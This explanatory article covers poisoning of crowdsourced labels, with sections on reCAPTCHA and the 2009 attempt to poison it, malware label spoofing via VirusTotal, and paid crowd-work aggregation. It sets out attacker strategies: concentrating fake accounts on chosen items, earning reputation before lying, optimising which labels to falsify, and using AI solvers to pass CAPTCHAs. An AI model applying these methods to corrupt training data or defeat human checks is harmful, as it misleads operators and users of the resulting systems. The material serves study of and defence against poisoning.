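# Poisoning of crowdsourced labels, from reCAPTCHA to traffic reports and malware submissions

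## How public contributions become training labels

Many machine-learning systems learn from labelled examples, such as a file marked "malicious", an e-mail that somebody marked as spam, or a scanned word paired with the text that a reader typed for it. A *label* is the answer attached to each example. Expert labelling is expensive, so operators often collect labels from the public, which is called crowdsourcing. A *contributor* is any person, account, device or program that supplies a label, report, rating or file. Because almost anyone can contribute, some people submit falsehoods on purpose. *Poisoning* means supplying false or selected contributions so that the system learns something wrong.

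Poisoning has happened outside the laboratory. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, mentions Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that was meant to learn language from its users but learned offensive statements from them. It also describes a group of extremists who tried to corrupt Google's image search by submitting pictures of portable ovens on wheels under the tag "Jewish baby strollers".

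### The path of one contribution

*Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual arrangement. An operator wants to label a set of items, for example by rating how much emotion each of 700 short texts expresses. The operator gives each text to several contributors, because any one of them may be wrong. An *aggregation rule* then combines their answers into one label per text. The rule may be a majority vote, an average, or a weighted vote in which some contributors count for more than others. The labels go into a training set, from which a model learns to label texts that no human has read.

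*Trust Under Siege* (Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, 2025) traces the whole path from public contribution to training label in malware detection, where it is longer. Anyone can upload a file to VirusTotal, a service that runs it past about 70 commercial antivirus engines and stores it with their verdicts. Researchers and security firms download these files and count how many engines flagged each one. If the count exceeds a threshold they choose, the file enters their training set as malicious. Because the verdicts come from the engines, an attacker who contributes only files can still influence the labels.

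The trained model affects what people contribute next. When a spam filter hides a message, most users lose the chance to report it, and text written by a model may end up in the next training set. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) shows that retraining a deployed model on data shaped by its own past outputs can make it more useful while amplifying its biases. A false label that changes a model's output could presumably spread the same way, although the paper studies bias without an attacker.

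### What an attacker can change

Often the easiest thing for an attacker to change is the number of accounts they control. A *fake account*, called a Sybil in the literature, is one of many identities run by one attacker. According to *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020), an adversary with a few Reddit accounts or Android devices can easily inject data into the training sets of models that learn from those sources. Paid crowdsourcing offers little protection by itself, because *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (2011) describes its workers as "neither persistent nor identifiable". An operator may never see the same worker twice, and may not notice when one attacker returns many times under different names.

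A malicious contributor can give the opposite of the true answer or choose a false one that is harder to detect. Fang and colleagues kept each false value between the lowest and highest honest answers so that it would not stand out. In their emotion experiment, contributors scored texts from −100 to 100, and ten honest people scored each text. When malicious contributors made up 10% of the crowd, the targeted scores had a mean squared shift of 93.69, which is a root-mean-square shift of about 9.7 points. This happened even though honest contributors were the majority on every targeted text. A majority offers less protection on a numerical scale than on a yes/no question, because every answer with any weight moves an average a little.

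An attacker may also control the items being labelled. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes malware classification as a realistic case in which the attacker submits the file but somebody else decides its label. Lan and colleagues inserted a small, known malicious file into a folder of a harmless Android app where it would never run, and about 20 antivirus engines on average then flagged the app. They call this *label spoofing*, which means altering a harmless item so that honest labellers give it the wrong label.

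Some systems give attackers more choice than others over which items to label. Paid platforms usually assign the work, but users of Digg, Amazon or Yelp pick what to rate, as Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman (2017) point out in *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*. An attacker can therefore aim twenty fake accounts at one obscure product, where they may write most of the reviews, instead of scattering them over a million products, where they would have almost no effect.

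Bad data can also enter after a model is first trained or after a worker has proved accurate. *Man vs. Machine* (2014), a study of systems that detect malicious crowd workers, notes that operators must retrain these models periodically, and each retraining gives attackers another chance to pollute the data. Jagabathula and colleagues describe workers who label the first few items accurately and the rest at random, so an operator who checked only the first items would miss them.

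### Indiscriminate and targeted attacks

An *indiscriminate attack* poisons data to lower a model's overall accuracy. A *targeted attack* poisons data to change the results for chosen items while keeping overall accuracy normal. Much of the literature, including NIST, classifies indiscriminate poisoning as an "availability" attack and targeted poisoning as an "integrity" attack. Cinà and colleagues separate the two pairs of terms. They use "targeted" and "indiscriminate" to describe which items are affected, and "integrity" and "availability" to describe whether the system still works normally for everyone else.

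The two aims require very different amounts of poisoned data. Lan and colleagues tried both on a dataset of 40,000 Android apps. Spoofed labels on 1% of the apps cut the performance of malware detectors at low false-alarm rates by 15%. To make a detector flag one harmless app as malware, they needed to poison only 0.015% of the training data, and in some settings five doctored copies of the app were enough.

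Targeted poisoning is also harder to detect. NIST observes that indiscriminate poisoning usually shows up in standard performance metrics because it degrades them so much, and calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against". An operator who tests a detector on several thousand apps will notice a general decline in performance, but the test set probably does not include the one app that the attacker cares about.

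### Carelessness and honest disagreement

Most wrong labels come from people who are not trying to deceive anyone. Crowd work is tedious and badly paid, and *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation* points out that errors are common even among workers who try. It uses the word "spammers" only for workers who submit arbitrary answers to collect the fee. Spammers are dishonest towards their employer, but they are not trying to teach the model a particular falsehood, so what they do is not poisoning in the sense used here.

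Honest disagreement is harder to distinguish from error, because a label that looks wrong may not be wrong. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two in *VariErr NLI*. They gave four annotators 500 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. The annotators could choose more than one label and had to write a one-sentence reason for each. At least a month later, the same four people judged all 1,933 reasons, including their own, without seeing who had written them. The team counted a label as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their own reason for it.

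By that standard, 129 of the 878 distinct labels were errors. The remaining labels still averaged 1.5 per pair, so much of the disagreement was real. The team drew its pairs from a collection on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so ordinary items would presumably show less disagreement. One pair concerned newspaper inserts that "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece" and the claim that they can cost as much as $5. An annotator called this a contradiction and later withdrew the label, though two of the other three found the reasoning sound. Even with written reasons and a second look, it is hard to tell a mistake from a defensible reading. The procedure also depends on good faith, because an annotator who deliberately gives a false label will approve it on review.

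Disagreement of this kind is common in the data used to train chatbots. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites evidence that over 30% of the examples in two datasets of human preferences, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, contain disagreement, and that pure annotation error explains fewer than a quarter of those cases. In the case study of *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), disagreement followed stable tendencies of individual annotators, some of whom were consistently stricter than others.

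Attackers are hard to identify from their answers alone, because poisoning depends on the contributor's intention, which the operator can't see. Jagabathula and colleagues assume that most contributors are honest and treat unusual patterns of labels as a sign of an adversary, but an honest contributor with unusual standards also produces an unusual pattern.

### Why a majority vote corrects mistakes but not collusion

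Take a single yes/no item, such as "Is this message spam?", and five contributors who are each right 80% of the time. Suppose that their errors are independent, meaning that one person's mistake makes another's neither more nor less likely. The majority is right if at least three of the five are right:

- exactly three right: 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.205
- exactly four right: 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 0.410
- all five right: 0.8⁵ = 0.328

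The total is 94.2%. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, give the general formula. With 2N + 1 contributors who are each right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

$$q = \sum_{i=0}^{N} \binom{2N+1}{i}\, p^{\,2N+1-i}\,(1-p)^{i}$$

where i is the number of wrong answers. Eleven contributors instead of five would raise the figure to 98.8%. This is why operators pay for the same answer several times over.

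Now suppose 20% of a large crowd are liars who know the right answer and always give the other one, and the operator fills each of the five seats at random. A seat produces a correct answer only if an honest person fills it and makes no mistake, so p drops to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the majority is right only 74.9% of the time. Repetition still helps, since one seat would give 64% and eleven would give 83.4%. Sheng and colleagues show that a majority beats a single contributor only while p is above one half, and that below one half each additional pair of contributors makes the label worse. In this example, p falls to one half when liars make up 37.5% of the crowd.

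Finally, suppose three liars can choose which item to label. They supply three of its five labels, so the other two contributors cannot outvote them, however careful they are, and the majority is right 0% of the time. Collecting eleven labels per item only raises the number of accounts the attacker needs to six. If the operator has 1,000 such items and the liars attack just one, the expected accuracy over the set falls from 94.2% to 94.1%, which nobody would notice.

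The difference between 74.9% and zero arises because the liars in the last case all answer the same items. In both cases they lie every time, and on a yes/no item they automatically give the same wrong answer. Repetition works when mistakes are independent, because they tend to fall on different items and get outvoted. *Collusion*, in which several contributors agree on what to answer, breaks that assumption. Three colluding answers count as three votes but carry no more information than one.

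With *random assignment*, the operator randomly chooses who labels each item instead of letting contributors choose, which makes it harder for dishonest contributors to concentrate their labels on one item. If a crowd of 100 includes three liars and the operator draws five people at random for an item, the chance that all three are drawn is 1 in 16,170. Disguising the items also helps. *Sequential Peer Prediction* (2016) gives the example of workers who agree in advance to answer one way on odd-numbered tasks and the other way on even-numbered ones. The operator can defeat this agreement by shuffling the task numbers for each worker.

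Random assignment has limits. If an attacker's fake accounts make up 20% of the crowd, they will by chance hold a majority of the five seats on 5.8% of the items, and if they make up half the crowd, they will hold a majority on half the items. *Adversarial Task Allocation* (2017) considers an attacker who waits until the operator has assigned the work and then attacks one of the workers, so random assignment no longer hides who has which item. Some systems cannot assign items at all, such as traffic reporting, where drivers can only report on the road they are driving along.

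A better aggregation rule can sometimes find colluders. Two independent people who are each right 80% of the time should agree on 68% of yes/no items, so a pair that agrees much more often is suspicious. *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries* (Kleindessner and Awasthi, 2018) builds on this idea with a method that can estimate everyone's error rate even when almost half the crowd colludes. But the method works only if more than half of contributors make errors independently and less than half the time, and if each pair has labeled enough of the same items to compare. With new accounts that each label only one item, there is little to compare.

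Jagabathula and colleagues prove that if honest workers never err, k sophisticated adversaries can make themselves indistinguishable from k honest workers. For some items, no aggregation rule that ignores the identities of workers and items can then do better than random guessing. The operator needs information beyond the workers' answers to tell the two groups apart. One possible source is the *test question*, an item whose answer the operator already knows and uses to check contributors, though Jagabathula and colleagues warn that collecting enough known answers can be difficult and expensive.

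Each of seven cases illustrates a different defence. reCAPTCHA, which had web users type distorted words, relied on test questions. Paid crowd work illustrates weighted voting, and spam and phishing reports illustrate reputation, a weight that contributors earn by past behaviour. Traffic reports illustrate checking for evidence that a driver is really on the road, and malware submissions illustrate requiring a minimum number of antivirus engines to agree. Community Notes, where users of the social network X add context to posts, uses bridging, which rewards agreement between people who usually disagree. Votes on AI answers illustrate random assignment, in which the operator picks at random which answers each voter compares.

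## reCAPTCHA and the 2009 attempt to poison it

A CAPTCHA is a short test that a website uses to check that a visitor is a person, not a program. Early versions asked the visitor to type a few distorted letters. Von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues, in *reCAPTCHA* (2008), estimated that people typed more than 100 million of these a day, taking hundreds of thousands of hours. Their system, also called reCAPTCHA, put that time to use by showing people words from old books and newspapers that software could not read, so that their typing both served as a security test and produced a label.

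### How two words produced one label

Two optical character recognition (OCR) programs, which turn scanned pages into text, first read each page. If their readings of a word differed, or the word was not in an English dictionary, the system marked it as suspicious. It showed the suspicious word to a web user beside a test word whose answer it already had. It added extra distortion to both words and put them in random order. A user who typed the test word correctly passed, and the system recorded their other answer as a vote on the suspicious word.

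reCAPTCHA chose the spelling of each word by weighted vote. Each human answer counted as one vote and each OCR reading as half a vote, and a spelling needed at least 2.5 votes to win. Suppose the printed word is "modern", and one OCR program reads it correctly while the other reads "modem". If two people type "modern", that spelling reaches 2.5 votes and is accepted. If both programs misread the word, three people have to agree. About 68% of words needed only two human answers, and about 4% either needed six or more or were unreadable.

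A word could also be promoted to the pool of test words if the first three human answers matched each other and differed from both OCR readings. This kept the test hard for machines, because the pool contained only words that both programs had failed to read. It also meant that the public supplied the answers to the test.

To measure accuracy, the team had two professionals transcribe 50 *New York Times* articles from five years between 1860 and 1970. reCAPTCHA got 216 of the 24,080 words wrong (99.1% accuracy), while a standard OCR program got 3,976 wrong (83.5%). The professionals' transcripts contained 189 errors before the team corrected them. The vote was therefore about as accurate as expert labelling when contributors typed in good faith, but the experiment did not test what would happen if some contributors lied.

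### Why the designers thought poisoning was infeasible

Von Ahn and colleagues did see the danger. In note 13 of the paper they write that the practical concern is an adversary who submits "large quantities of bogus answers", because users supply the answers to the test words. They call the attack infeasible. For a false reading to become a test word, the first three answers must match, and each must come with a correct answer to a different test word. The pool held more than 100,000 test words, all equally likely to appear, so a guesser would get three right with probability

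$$\left(\frac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^3 = \frac{1}{10^{15}}$$

This is correct for a program that guesses. But a person can read the test word, type it correctly and lie about the other one, because the test word only checks whether someone can read. Users passed 96.1% of reCAPTCHA challenges, so three liars who read as well as the average user would all pass with probability 0.961³, or about 0.89.

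An attacker has to work out which word is the test, because a false answer to that word fails the challenge and the system ignores the other answer. Guessing at random would waste half the attempts. That would slow the attacker down, but the odds of success would still be far better than 1 in 10¹⁵.

### The attack during the *Time* poll

In April 2009 a loose online group called Anonymous tried to poison reCAPTCHA. Its members were rigging *Time* magazine's online poll on the world's most influential people so that the first letters of the top 21 names would spell a message. Music Machinery's *moot wins, Time Inc. loses*, a blog post from that month, describes how they did it. Their scripts cast thousands of votes a minute. About two weeks before the result, *Time* added reCAPTCHA to the poll, and the scripts stopped working at once. The group tried to read the reCAPTCHA words with OCR software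 and gave up after a few days.

Then they noticed that reCAPTCHA had a known answer for only one of its two words. They planned to type the easier-looking word correctly and enter the same obscene word for the other, thousands of times. If enough unknown words acquired that label, a script could type the obscene word every time and pass the test. The members also liked the idea that the word would turn up in digitised books for years to come.

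Scripted voting never resumed. Instead, a core group of about a dozen people restored the message by voting by hand, some for more than 40 hours. Knowing the two-word design helped them mainly by saving time, since they had to type only one of the words correctly.

reCAPTCHA's developers responded within two days. Von Ahn told Music Machinery that the service handled over 400 million CAPTCHAs a week and sent each word to multiple random users. The attackers had submitted about 200,000 entries, he said, and would have needed at least 100 times more to get anywhere, even before other safeguards. Ben Maurer, the chief engineer, added that filters detected people who always typed offensive answers. A commenter objected that the word didn't have to be offensive, and that a flood of "cabbage" would work equally well. Maurer replied that this was only one of the filters, and that even without it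 a false result was "essentially impossible". In a support thread, Scott C's *Time.com Hack of reCAPTCHA* (2009), he put the typing at hundreds of hours.

All of this is the operator's account. Neither man explained the other filters or gave a count of false labels that an outsider could check. The figure of 200,000 covers everything the group typed after *Time* added the test, so presumably fewer entries contained the false word.

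### How many liars the attack needed

The published numbers allow a rough check. If all 200,000 entries were false and arrived in one week, they made up a share p = 0.0005 of that week's 400 million answers. If words were assigned at random, the probability that the group supplied the first three answers to a given word was p³ = 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 8 billion.

In its first year, reCAPTCHA used about 2.7 challenges for every word it deciphered. At that rate, 400 million challenges a week would decipher roughly 147 million words. The group could therefore expect to produce about 0.02 false test words a week, or about one a year at the same pace.

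With 100 times as many entries, p is about 0.05. The chance per word is a million times higher, at 1 in 8,000, which would produce an average of about 18,000 false test words a week. Von Ahn's threshold looks about right, ignoring the operator's other filters.

The weekly average somewhat understates the risk. At its peak the group cast about 200 votes a minute, while reCAPTCHA handled an average of about 40,000 challenges a minute, so the group's share was briefly closer to 0.005. If the group had typed all 200,000 entries at that speed, and the answers to each word had arrived close together, the expected yield would have been about two words instead of 0.02, still far too few to get a script through.

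Now suppose one honest answer arrives among the first three. The word can no longer become a test word, because the first three answers do not match. But the false spelling can still end up in the book. Two false votes are not enough to win, so the system asks a fourth person, and if that person also belongs to the group the false spelling has three votes. The honest answer may come first, second or third, so the total chance of a false transcription is

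$$p^3 + 3p^3(1-p) \approx 4p^3$$

This comes to about 1 in 2 billion at p = 0.0005 and 1 in 2,100 at p = 0.05. The formula assumes that honest users agree and that one OCR program read the word correctly, so a second honest answer would have settled the transcription. One honest answer therefore fully protects the pool of test words, but a false transcription is still possible, though harder to achieve.

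The group would also have had a better chance with a false answer that matched an OCR error, because each OCR program's reading counted as half a vote even when it was wrong. If one program had misread "modern" as "modem", someone who typed "modem" would have needed only one accomplice. The false spelling would have won if the group supplied any two of the first three answers, because one honest answer and the correct OCR reading made only 1.5 votes. The chance of that was about 3p², or 1 in 1.3 million at the group's actual size. If its members had somehow guessed the software's misreading every time, they could have put about 110 wrong words a week into the transcriptions. A filter for offensive or repeated answers would probably have missed them. None of these words could have become test words, though, because a test word had to differ from both OCR readings.

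The plan to revive the scripts had another flaw. reCAPTCHA served common and rare test words equally often so that a program could not gain an advantage by typing "today" every time. If the same adjustment applied to false labels, thousands of images labelled with one obscene word would have counted as a single entry in a pool of more than 100,000, and a script that typed that word would have done no better than one that guessed.

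The test word did little to stop human attackers, who could read it. Random assignment and the enormous volume of honest answers did more to protect the database. Attackers could not choose which words they received, although some other platforms do let people choose their items. The pool of test words was also too large for leaked answers to be much use, unlike the smaller sets of test questions on paid platforms.

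### The move to images

Google bought reCAPTCHA in late 2009. By 2014, software could read distorted text with over 99% accuracy, according to *Dazed & Confused* (Searles, Prapty and Tsudik, 2023). The paper reports that Google began switching to image classification in 2012, with pictures from Street View, and finished in 2014. In the newer version, the user first ticks a box, and the software judges from behaviour and cookies whether the visitor seems human. If that is unclear, the user has to pick out the pictures that contain, say, a bus.

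The 2008 paper set out the voting rule for words in full. For the image version, Pixel Envy's *ReCAPTCHA and Touch Faith* notes that Google does not disclose exactly how it works, so most of what is known about how it handles answers comes from outside experiments. Sivakorn, Polakis and Keromytis, in *I Am Robot* (2016), solved challenges by hand and made deliberate mistakes. They could still pass if they selected one wrong image along with all the correct ones, or if they missed one correct image when there were more than two. In a few cases they passed with two right and two wrong selections.

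The team inferred from this that Google was mixing images it had already identified with images it was unsure about, as the word version had done. If a user selected the known images correctly and also chose an unknown one, the system could attach the label to it. This is a reasonable guess based on a handful of cases, and Google changed the image challenges after the team reported its findings. If the guess was right, submitting false labels was easier than in 2009, because users could pass the test despite an error.

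The team also looked for a reputation system. They gave wrong answers every hour for a week from browsers that carried the same Google tracking cookies. When they then used a normal browser, Google only required them to click the checkbox. Bad answers apparently did not count against a cookie, although the team found that Google accounts did have a reputation.

Google has disclosed little more about how it uses the answers. Sivakorn and colleagues report that users' readings of street numbers once helped make Google Maps more precise. In 2021 Google said that it used information from reCAPTCHA Enterprise, the successor product, only to provide and improve that product and for general security. Pixel Envy notes that believing this statement requires trusting Google, but finds no evidence that the company is misusing the data. If the statement is complete, a poisoned image label could now damage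 reCAPTCHA but not a map or a self-driving car.

In *Dazed & Confused*, Searles and colleagues estimate that reCAPTCHA's labels could be worth between $8.75 billion and $32.3 billion per sale. They count about 250 billion word and image challenges and apply the value Google listed for labelled items, $35 to $129 per thousand. This assumes that every challenge produced a label somebody would buy, which the researchers could not check because Google's legal team had refused their request for large-scale data.

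### People and machines on image challenges

People are less accurate on these puzzles than one might expect. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, Nakatsuka et al., 2023) tested 1,400 paid participants on several kinds of CAPTCHA. They solved reCAPTCHA's image challenges correctly 81% of the time on the easy setting and 81.7% on the hard one. *Dazed & Confused* reports a higher figure, 93%, from 13 months of real account creation and password recovery at a university, where users passed 1,890 image challenges and failed 143. Those users were mostly students, many of them in computer science, and they needed the account. The 93% also counts every answer Google accepted, and Google may have tolerated a mistake in some of them.

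Programs reached this range years ago. In 2016, a program by Sivakorn and colleagues solved 70.78% of 2,235 live image challenges, and the 2023 study of paid participants cites a later program that achieved 85%.

General-purpose AI models have had more trouble. A Columbia University team reported in 2025 that leading commercial models averaged 15.7% on seven types of CAPTCHA, including reCAPTCHA, when they had to answer without reasoning first. The team's own system, which reasons step by step and checks its work, averaged 83.9%, according to ZDNet Korea's *나는 로봇이 아닙니다* ("I am not a robot"). *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026) reports that an open model trained for the task solved 84.2% of a mixed set of puzzles, up from 39.3% before training, while GPT-5.4 solved 56.8%.

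Success also depends heavily on the type of puzzle. In *HLL* (2026), a benchmark of ten kinds of CAPTCHA, Claude Opus 4.6 did best overall but still made errors selecting icons in order. Transcribing text, reCAPTCHA's original task, was the easiest for the models. *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) describes one transcript in which one of Anthropic's most capable models went over the same few shapes, looking for the odd one out, until the challenge expired.

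Machines now often pass reCAPTCHA. *Robot Visions* (2026) reports that a solver built from free models, with no special training, passed more than nine in ten of 500 live sessions, even though it solved only about half of the individual challenges. Presumably a session allows several attempts, so a solver can often be wrong and still pass.

### What happens to the labels when machines pass

The original design treated a correct answer to the test word as a sign that a person had read both words. When programs can pass the test, the answer to an unknown image may come from a program that is as likely to be wrong on that image as on any other. Worse, copies of the same program tend to make the same mistake.

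Suppose Google applied the 2008 rule to images, and 30% of answers came from a single solver. For an image that the solver misidentifies, the chance that it would supply all of the first three answers is 0.3³, or 2.7%. That is more than 200 times the chance that liars submitting 5% of answers would supply the first three for a given word. The effect would resemble collusion even though nobody intended to poison the system.

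Deliberate poisoning also takes less human labor when it is automated. In 2009 the group needed hundreds of hours to type 200,000 entries, so the 20 million that von Ahn described would have taken tens of thousands of hours. At the speed and success rate that Sivakorn and colleagues achieved in 2016, about 900 copies of a program could pass 20 million image challenges in a week. Google might notice the traffic, and it did block the researchers' fastest runs on the checkbox test.

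Answers from machines can still be useful as labels. *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (2026; abstract reprinted in Schneier, *Training AIs to Solve CAPTCHAs*, 2026) describes a solver that uses a slow, general model to train a fast, specialised one. Every answer from the general model becomes a training label, and the combined system solves 85.4% of challenges. The paper also describes a simulated year in which a CAPTCHA operator altered images to fool the fast model. The fast model recovered as well with labels that were right only about 70% of the time as it did with perfect labels.

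But an operator who can get such labels from a program has less reason to collect them from the public. Von Ahn and colleagues anticipated this for text. Test words made up about 4% of the words in their scanned books, so a program that could read 85% of them would have raised OCR accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points. With such a program, people's answers are useful mainly for the words it still gets wrong.

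Google has started to move away from puzzles. Since April 2026 it has been testing a version of reCAPTCHA that asks some suspicious visitors to scan a QR code with their phone, according to CommentCaMarche's *Ces nouveaux CAPTCHA de Google sont conçus pour résister aux IA*. The phone confirms to Google's or Apple's servers that it is a genuine device. The user doesn't read or identify anything, so this check produces no label to poison.

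## Paid crowd workers and the estimation of reliability

reCAPTCHA gave every user's answer the same weight. Platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people earn small sums for labelling items, can be more selective because they know which account gave which answers. After a worker has labelled a few hundred items, the operator can compare those labels with everyone else's and give careful workers more say than careless ones. This works well against people who guess and people who lie all the time. It works less well against someone who answers honestly until it matters, because honest answers earn weight that the attacker can later put behind a lie.

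### Reliability without an answer key

An operator who doesn't know the right answers can still learn a lot about workers' accuracy from how often they agree with one another. Suppose Ana labels yes/no items correctly 90% of the time, and Ben and Carla 60% of the time each, but the operator doesn't know these rates. If the three make mistakes independently, Ana and Ben agree when both are right or both are wrong, on 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of items. Ana and Carla also agree on 58%, and Ben and Carla on 52%.

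Those three percentages are enough to recover all three accuracies. For a worker with accuracy p, let q = 2p − 1, so that q is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. For any two workers, the product of their q values equals twice their rate of agreement minus one. That gives 0.16 for Ana and Ben, 0.16 for Ana and Carla, and 0.04 for Ben and Carla, so

$$q_{\text{Ana}}^2 = \frac{0.16 \times 0.16}{0.04} = 0.64$$

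Ana's q is therefore 0.8, which corresponds to an accuracy of 90%.

But −0.8 is also a square root of 0.64, so the agreement rates would be the same if Ana were right only 10% of the time and Ben and Carla only 40%. The operator cannot tell from agreement alone whether a crowd is mostly right or mostly wrong, and must either assume that workers generally do better than chance or check some answers personally.

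### The Dawid-Skene model

In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard method for larger crowds. It allows workers to label different items and choose from more than two possible labels. The model describes each worker by a *confusion matrix*, a table showing how often the worker gives each answer for each true label. One worker might recognise 90% of spam messages but also call 30% of legitimate messages spam. Another might miss half the spam but almost never mislabel a legitimate message.

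The operator knows neither the true labels nor the confusion matrices, though either would be easy to estimate from the other. The method therefore alternates between them, a procedure called *expectation-maximisation*. Miao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Attack under Disguise*, set out the two steps for yes/no items:

1. In the expectation step, the computer treats its current estimates of the workers' accuracy as correct and uses Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability that each item is a yes.
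2. In the maximisation step, it treats those probabilities as correct and re-estimates each worker's accuracy, separately for yes items and no items.

It repeats the two steps until the estimates settle, then labels an item "yes" if its probability is above one half. A simple majority vote can supply the starting point.

In the second step, uncertain items count partly as a "yes" and partly as a "no". Suppose a worker answered "yes", "yes" and "no" to three items whose current probabilities of being a "yes" are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. The worker's estimated accuracy on "yes" items is (0.9 + 0.8) / (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.2), or about 89%. On "no" items it is 0.8 / (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.8), or about 73%.

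Bayes' theorem also determines how much each vote should weigh. Take the simple case in which worker k has the same accuracy $p_k$ on both kinds of item, and yes and no are equally likely before anyone votes. This worker says yes with probability $p_k$ if the item is a yes, and with probability $1-p_k$ if it is a no. A yes vote therefore multiplies the odds of "yes" by $p_k/(1-p_k)$, and a no vote divides them by the same amount. If the workers' errors are independent, the factors multiply:

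$$\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})} = \prod_{k \text{ says yes}} \frac{p_k}{1-p_k} \;\times \prod_{k \text{ says no}} \frac{1-p_k}{p_k}$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Each yes vote adds, and each no vote subtracts, the weight

$$w_k = \log\frac{p_k}{1-p_k}$$

and the label is "yes" if the total is positive.

With natural logarithms, Ana's rating of 0.9 gives her a weight of 2.20, while Ben and Carla, at 0.6, get 0.41 each. If Ana says yes and the other two say no, Ana wins by 2.20 to 0.81. The odds in her favour are 9 / (1.5 × 1.5) = 4 to 1, so under the model her answer is 80% likely to be right. Outvoting her would take six workers rated 0.6.

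Someone who guesses has a rating of 0.5 and a weight of zero. A worker rated 0.1 has a weight of −2.20, so the model counts each of the worker's answers as evidence for the opposite answer, and they are as informative as Ana's. An account that lies about everything therefore does little damage once the model has identified it.

When a worker's accuracy differs between yes and no items, the two answers carry different weights. A cautious worker might catch 60% of spam and correctly pass 99% of legitimate messages. This worker's "spam" vote has a weight of log(0.60/0.01), or 4.09, but their "not spam" vote has a weight of only log(0.99/0.40), or 0.91. An attacker who wants a legitimate message labelled as spam therefore benefits most from an account that has rarely mislabelled legitimate messages as spam.

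### Lying only on the target

Tahmasebian et al., in *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning*, describe how an adversary can evade a model that estimates workers' reliability by answering some tasks correctly to keep a good rating and giving wrong answers on the targeted ones.

Suppose an attacker's account labels 95 items correctly and lies about five. If the model has the right label for all 100, it rates the account at 0.95 and gives its labels a weight of 2.94. An honest worker who is right 80% of the time has a weight of 1.39, so the attacker's account can outvote two such workers. On an item with five labels, two of the attacker's accounts would beat three honest workers by 5.89 to 4.16. Under a plain majority vote, the attacker would need three accounts.

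Once a lie becomes the model's estimate of the correct answer, the next maximisation step raises the attacker's rating and lowers the ratings of the honest workers who disagreed, which makes the attacker's other lies more likely to succeed. The attacker also gets paid for the 95 honest answers.

Many platforms keep each worker's rating from one job to the next. *Trustworthiness in Enterprise Crowdsourcing* (2018) warns that a malicious worker can build a reputation legitimately, intending to exploit it later. It also describes an easier method on Mechanical Turk, where a worker could get the best possible rating by posting tasks and answering them personally.

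### Choosing the best lies by computer

Miao and colleagues calculated which items an attacker should lie about. To measure the worst case, they assumed that the attacker knows the aggregation rule and every label the honest workers gave, for instance by intercepting the workers' traffic with the platform. A program looks for the labels that maximise the sum of the number of items whose final label changes and the reliability that the Dawid-Skene model will assign to the attacker's accounts.

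The two goals interact because changing the accounts' labels also changes their ratings. The program therefore alternates between running the Dawid-Skene model on the current labels and adjusting each of the accounts' labels slightly in the direction that improves the attacker's score. To allow small adjustments, it treats each of these labels as a probability between 0 and 1 and rounds it to a yes or no at the end. The resulting accounts agree with the crowd on items that they are unlikely to overturn and give false labels to items that are easier to change.

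The team tested this on three sets of real labels from crowd workers. In the first, 64 workers judged whether the smiles in 2,134 photographs were genuine. When malicious workers made up 27% of the total, the attack changed the labels of nearly half the photographs. The same number of workers who always contradicted the consensus, or who answered at random, had only a marginal effect.

Just two accounts changed the final labels of more than 10% of the photographs, or over 213. Each account submitted 250 labels, slightly fewer than the average honest worker, for a total of 500, counting both false and honest ones. Some of the changes may have been on photographs that neither account labelled, since the attack also shifts the reliability ratings of honest workers.

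The disguise also worked when 5% of workers were malicious: the model rated the attacker's accounts as highly reliable, on a par with good honest workers. It gave very low ratings to accounts that always gave false answers, and ratings of about 0.5 to accounts that answered at random.

The experiment's random assignment of items to malicious accounts did not prevent any of this, because the attack was indiscriminate and could use any item with a close vote.

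The attack was much less effective on the other datasets. It changed no more than about 2% of 1,000 tweets that workers had classified as positive or negative, even when 27% of the workers were malicious. Each tweet had 20 honest labels, compared with about eight for each photograph, which probably made close votes rarer. But the number of labels can't be the whole explanation. In the third dataset, workers judged whether two descriptions referred to the same product. Each of these items had only three honest labels, yet the attack changed a smaller share of them than of the photographs. Presumably people disagree more about whether a smile is genuine than about whether two products are the same.

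There are two other reasons for caution. An attacker rarely knows every honest label, and the attack had less effect when the attacker knew the labels for only some items, though it still had more effect than the simple attacks. The study counted how many labels changed, not how many became wrong. Some of the original labels on difficult photographs were probably wrong, and the attack may have corrected them by accident.

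In a second paper, Miao, Li and colleagues apply the approach to crowd sensing, in which people's devices report measurements. They consider indiscriminate and targeted attacks.

### When the answer is a number

For numerical answers, operators use a related family of methods called *truth discovery*. Fang and colleagues explain one of them, CRH (short for "conflict resolution on heterogeneous data"). It starts by giving all workers equal weight and averages their answers on each item. It then adds up the squared distances between each worker's answers and those averages, and gives worker u the weight

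$$w_u = \log\left(\frac{\text{total squared distance of all workers}}{\text{squared distance of worker } u}\right)$$

It recalculates the averages with the new weights and repeats the process until the numbers settle.

Suppose three workers have squared distances of 100, 400 and 500. Their weights are log 10, log 2.5 and log 2, or 2.30, 0.92 and 0.69. If they score a new text at 40, 10 and 10, a plain average gives 20, but CRH gives 27.7. A second method in the study, the Gaussian truth model, estimates how much each worker's answers vary around the truth and gives less weight to workers whose answers vary more.

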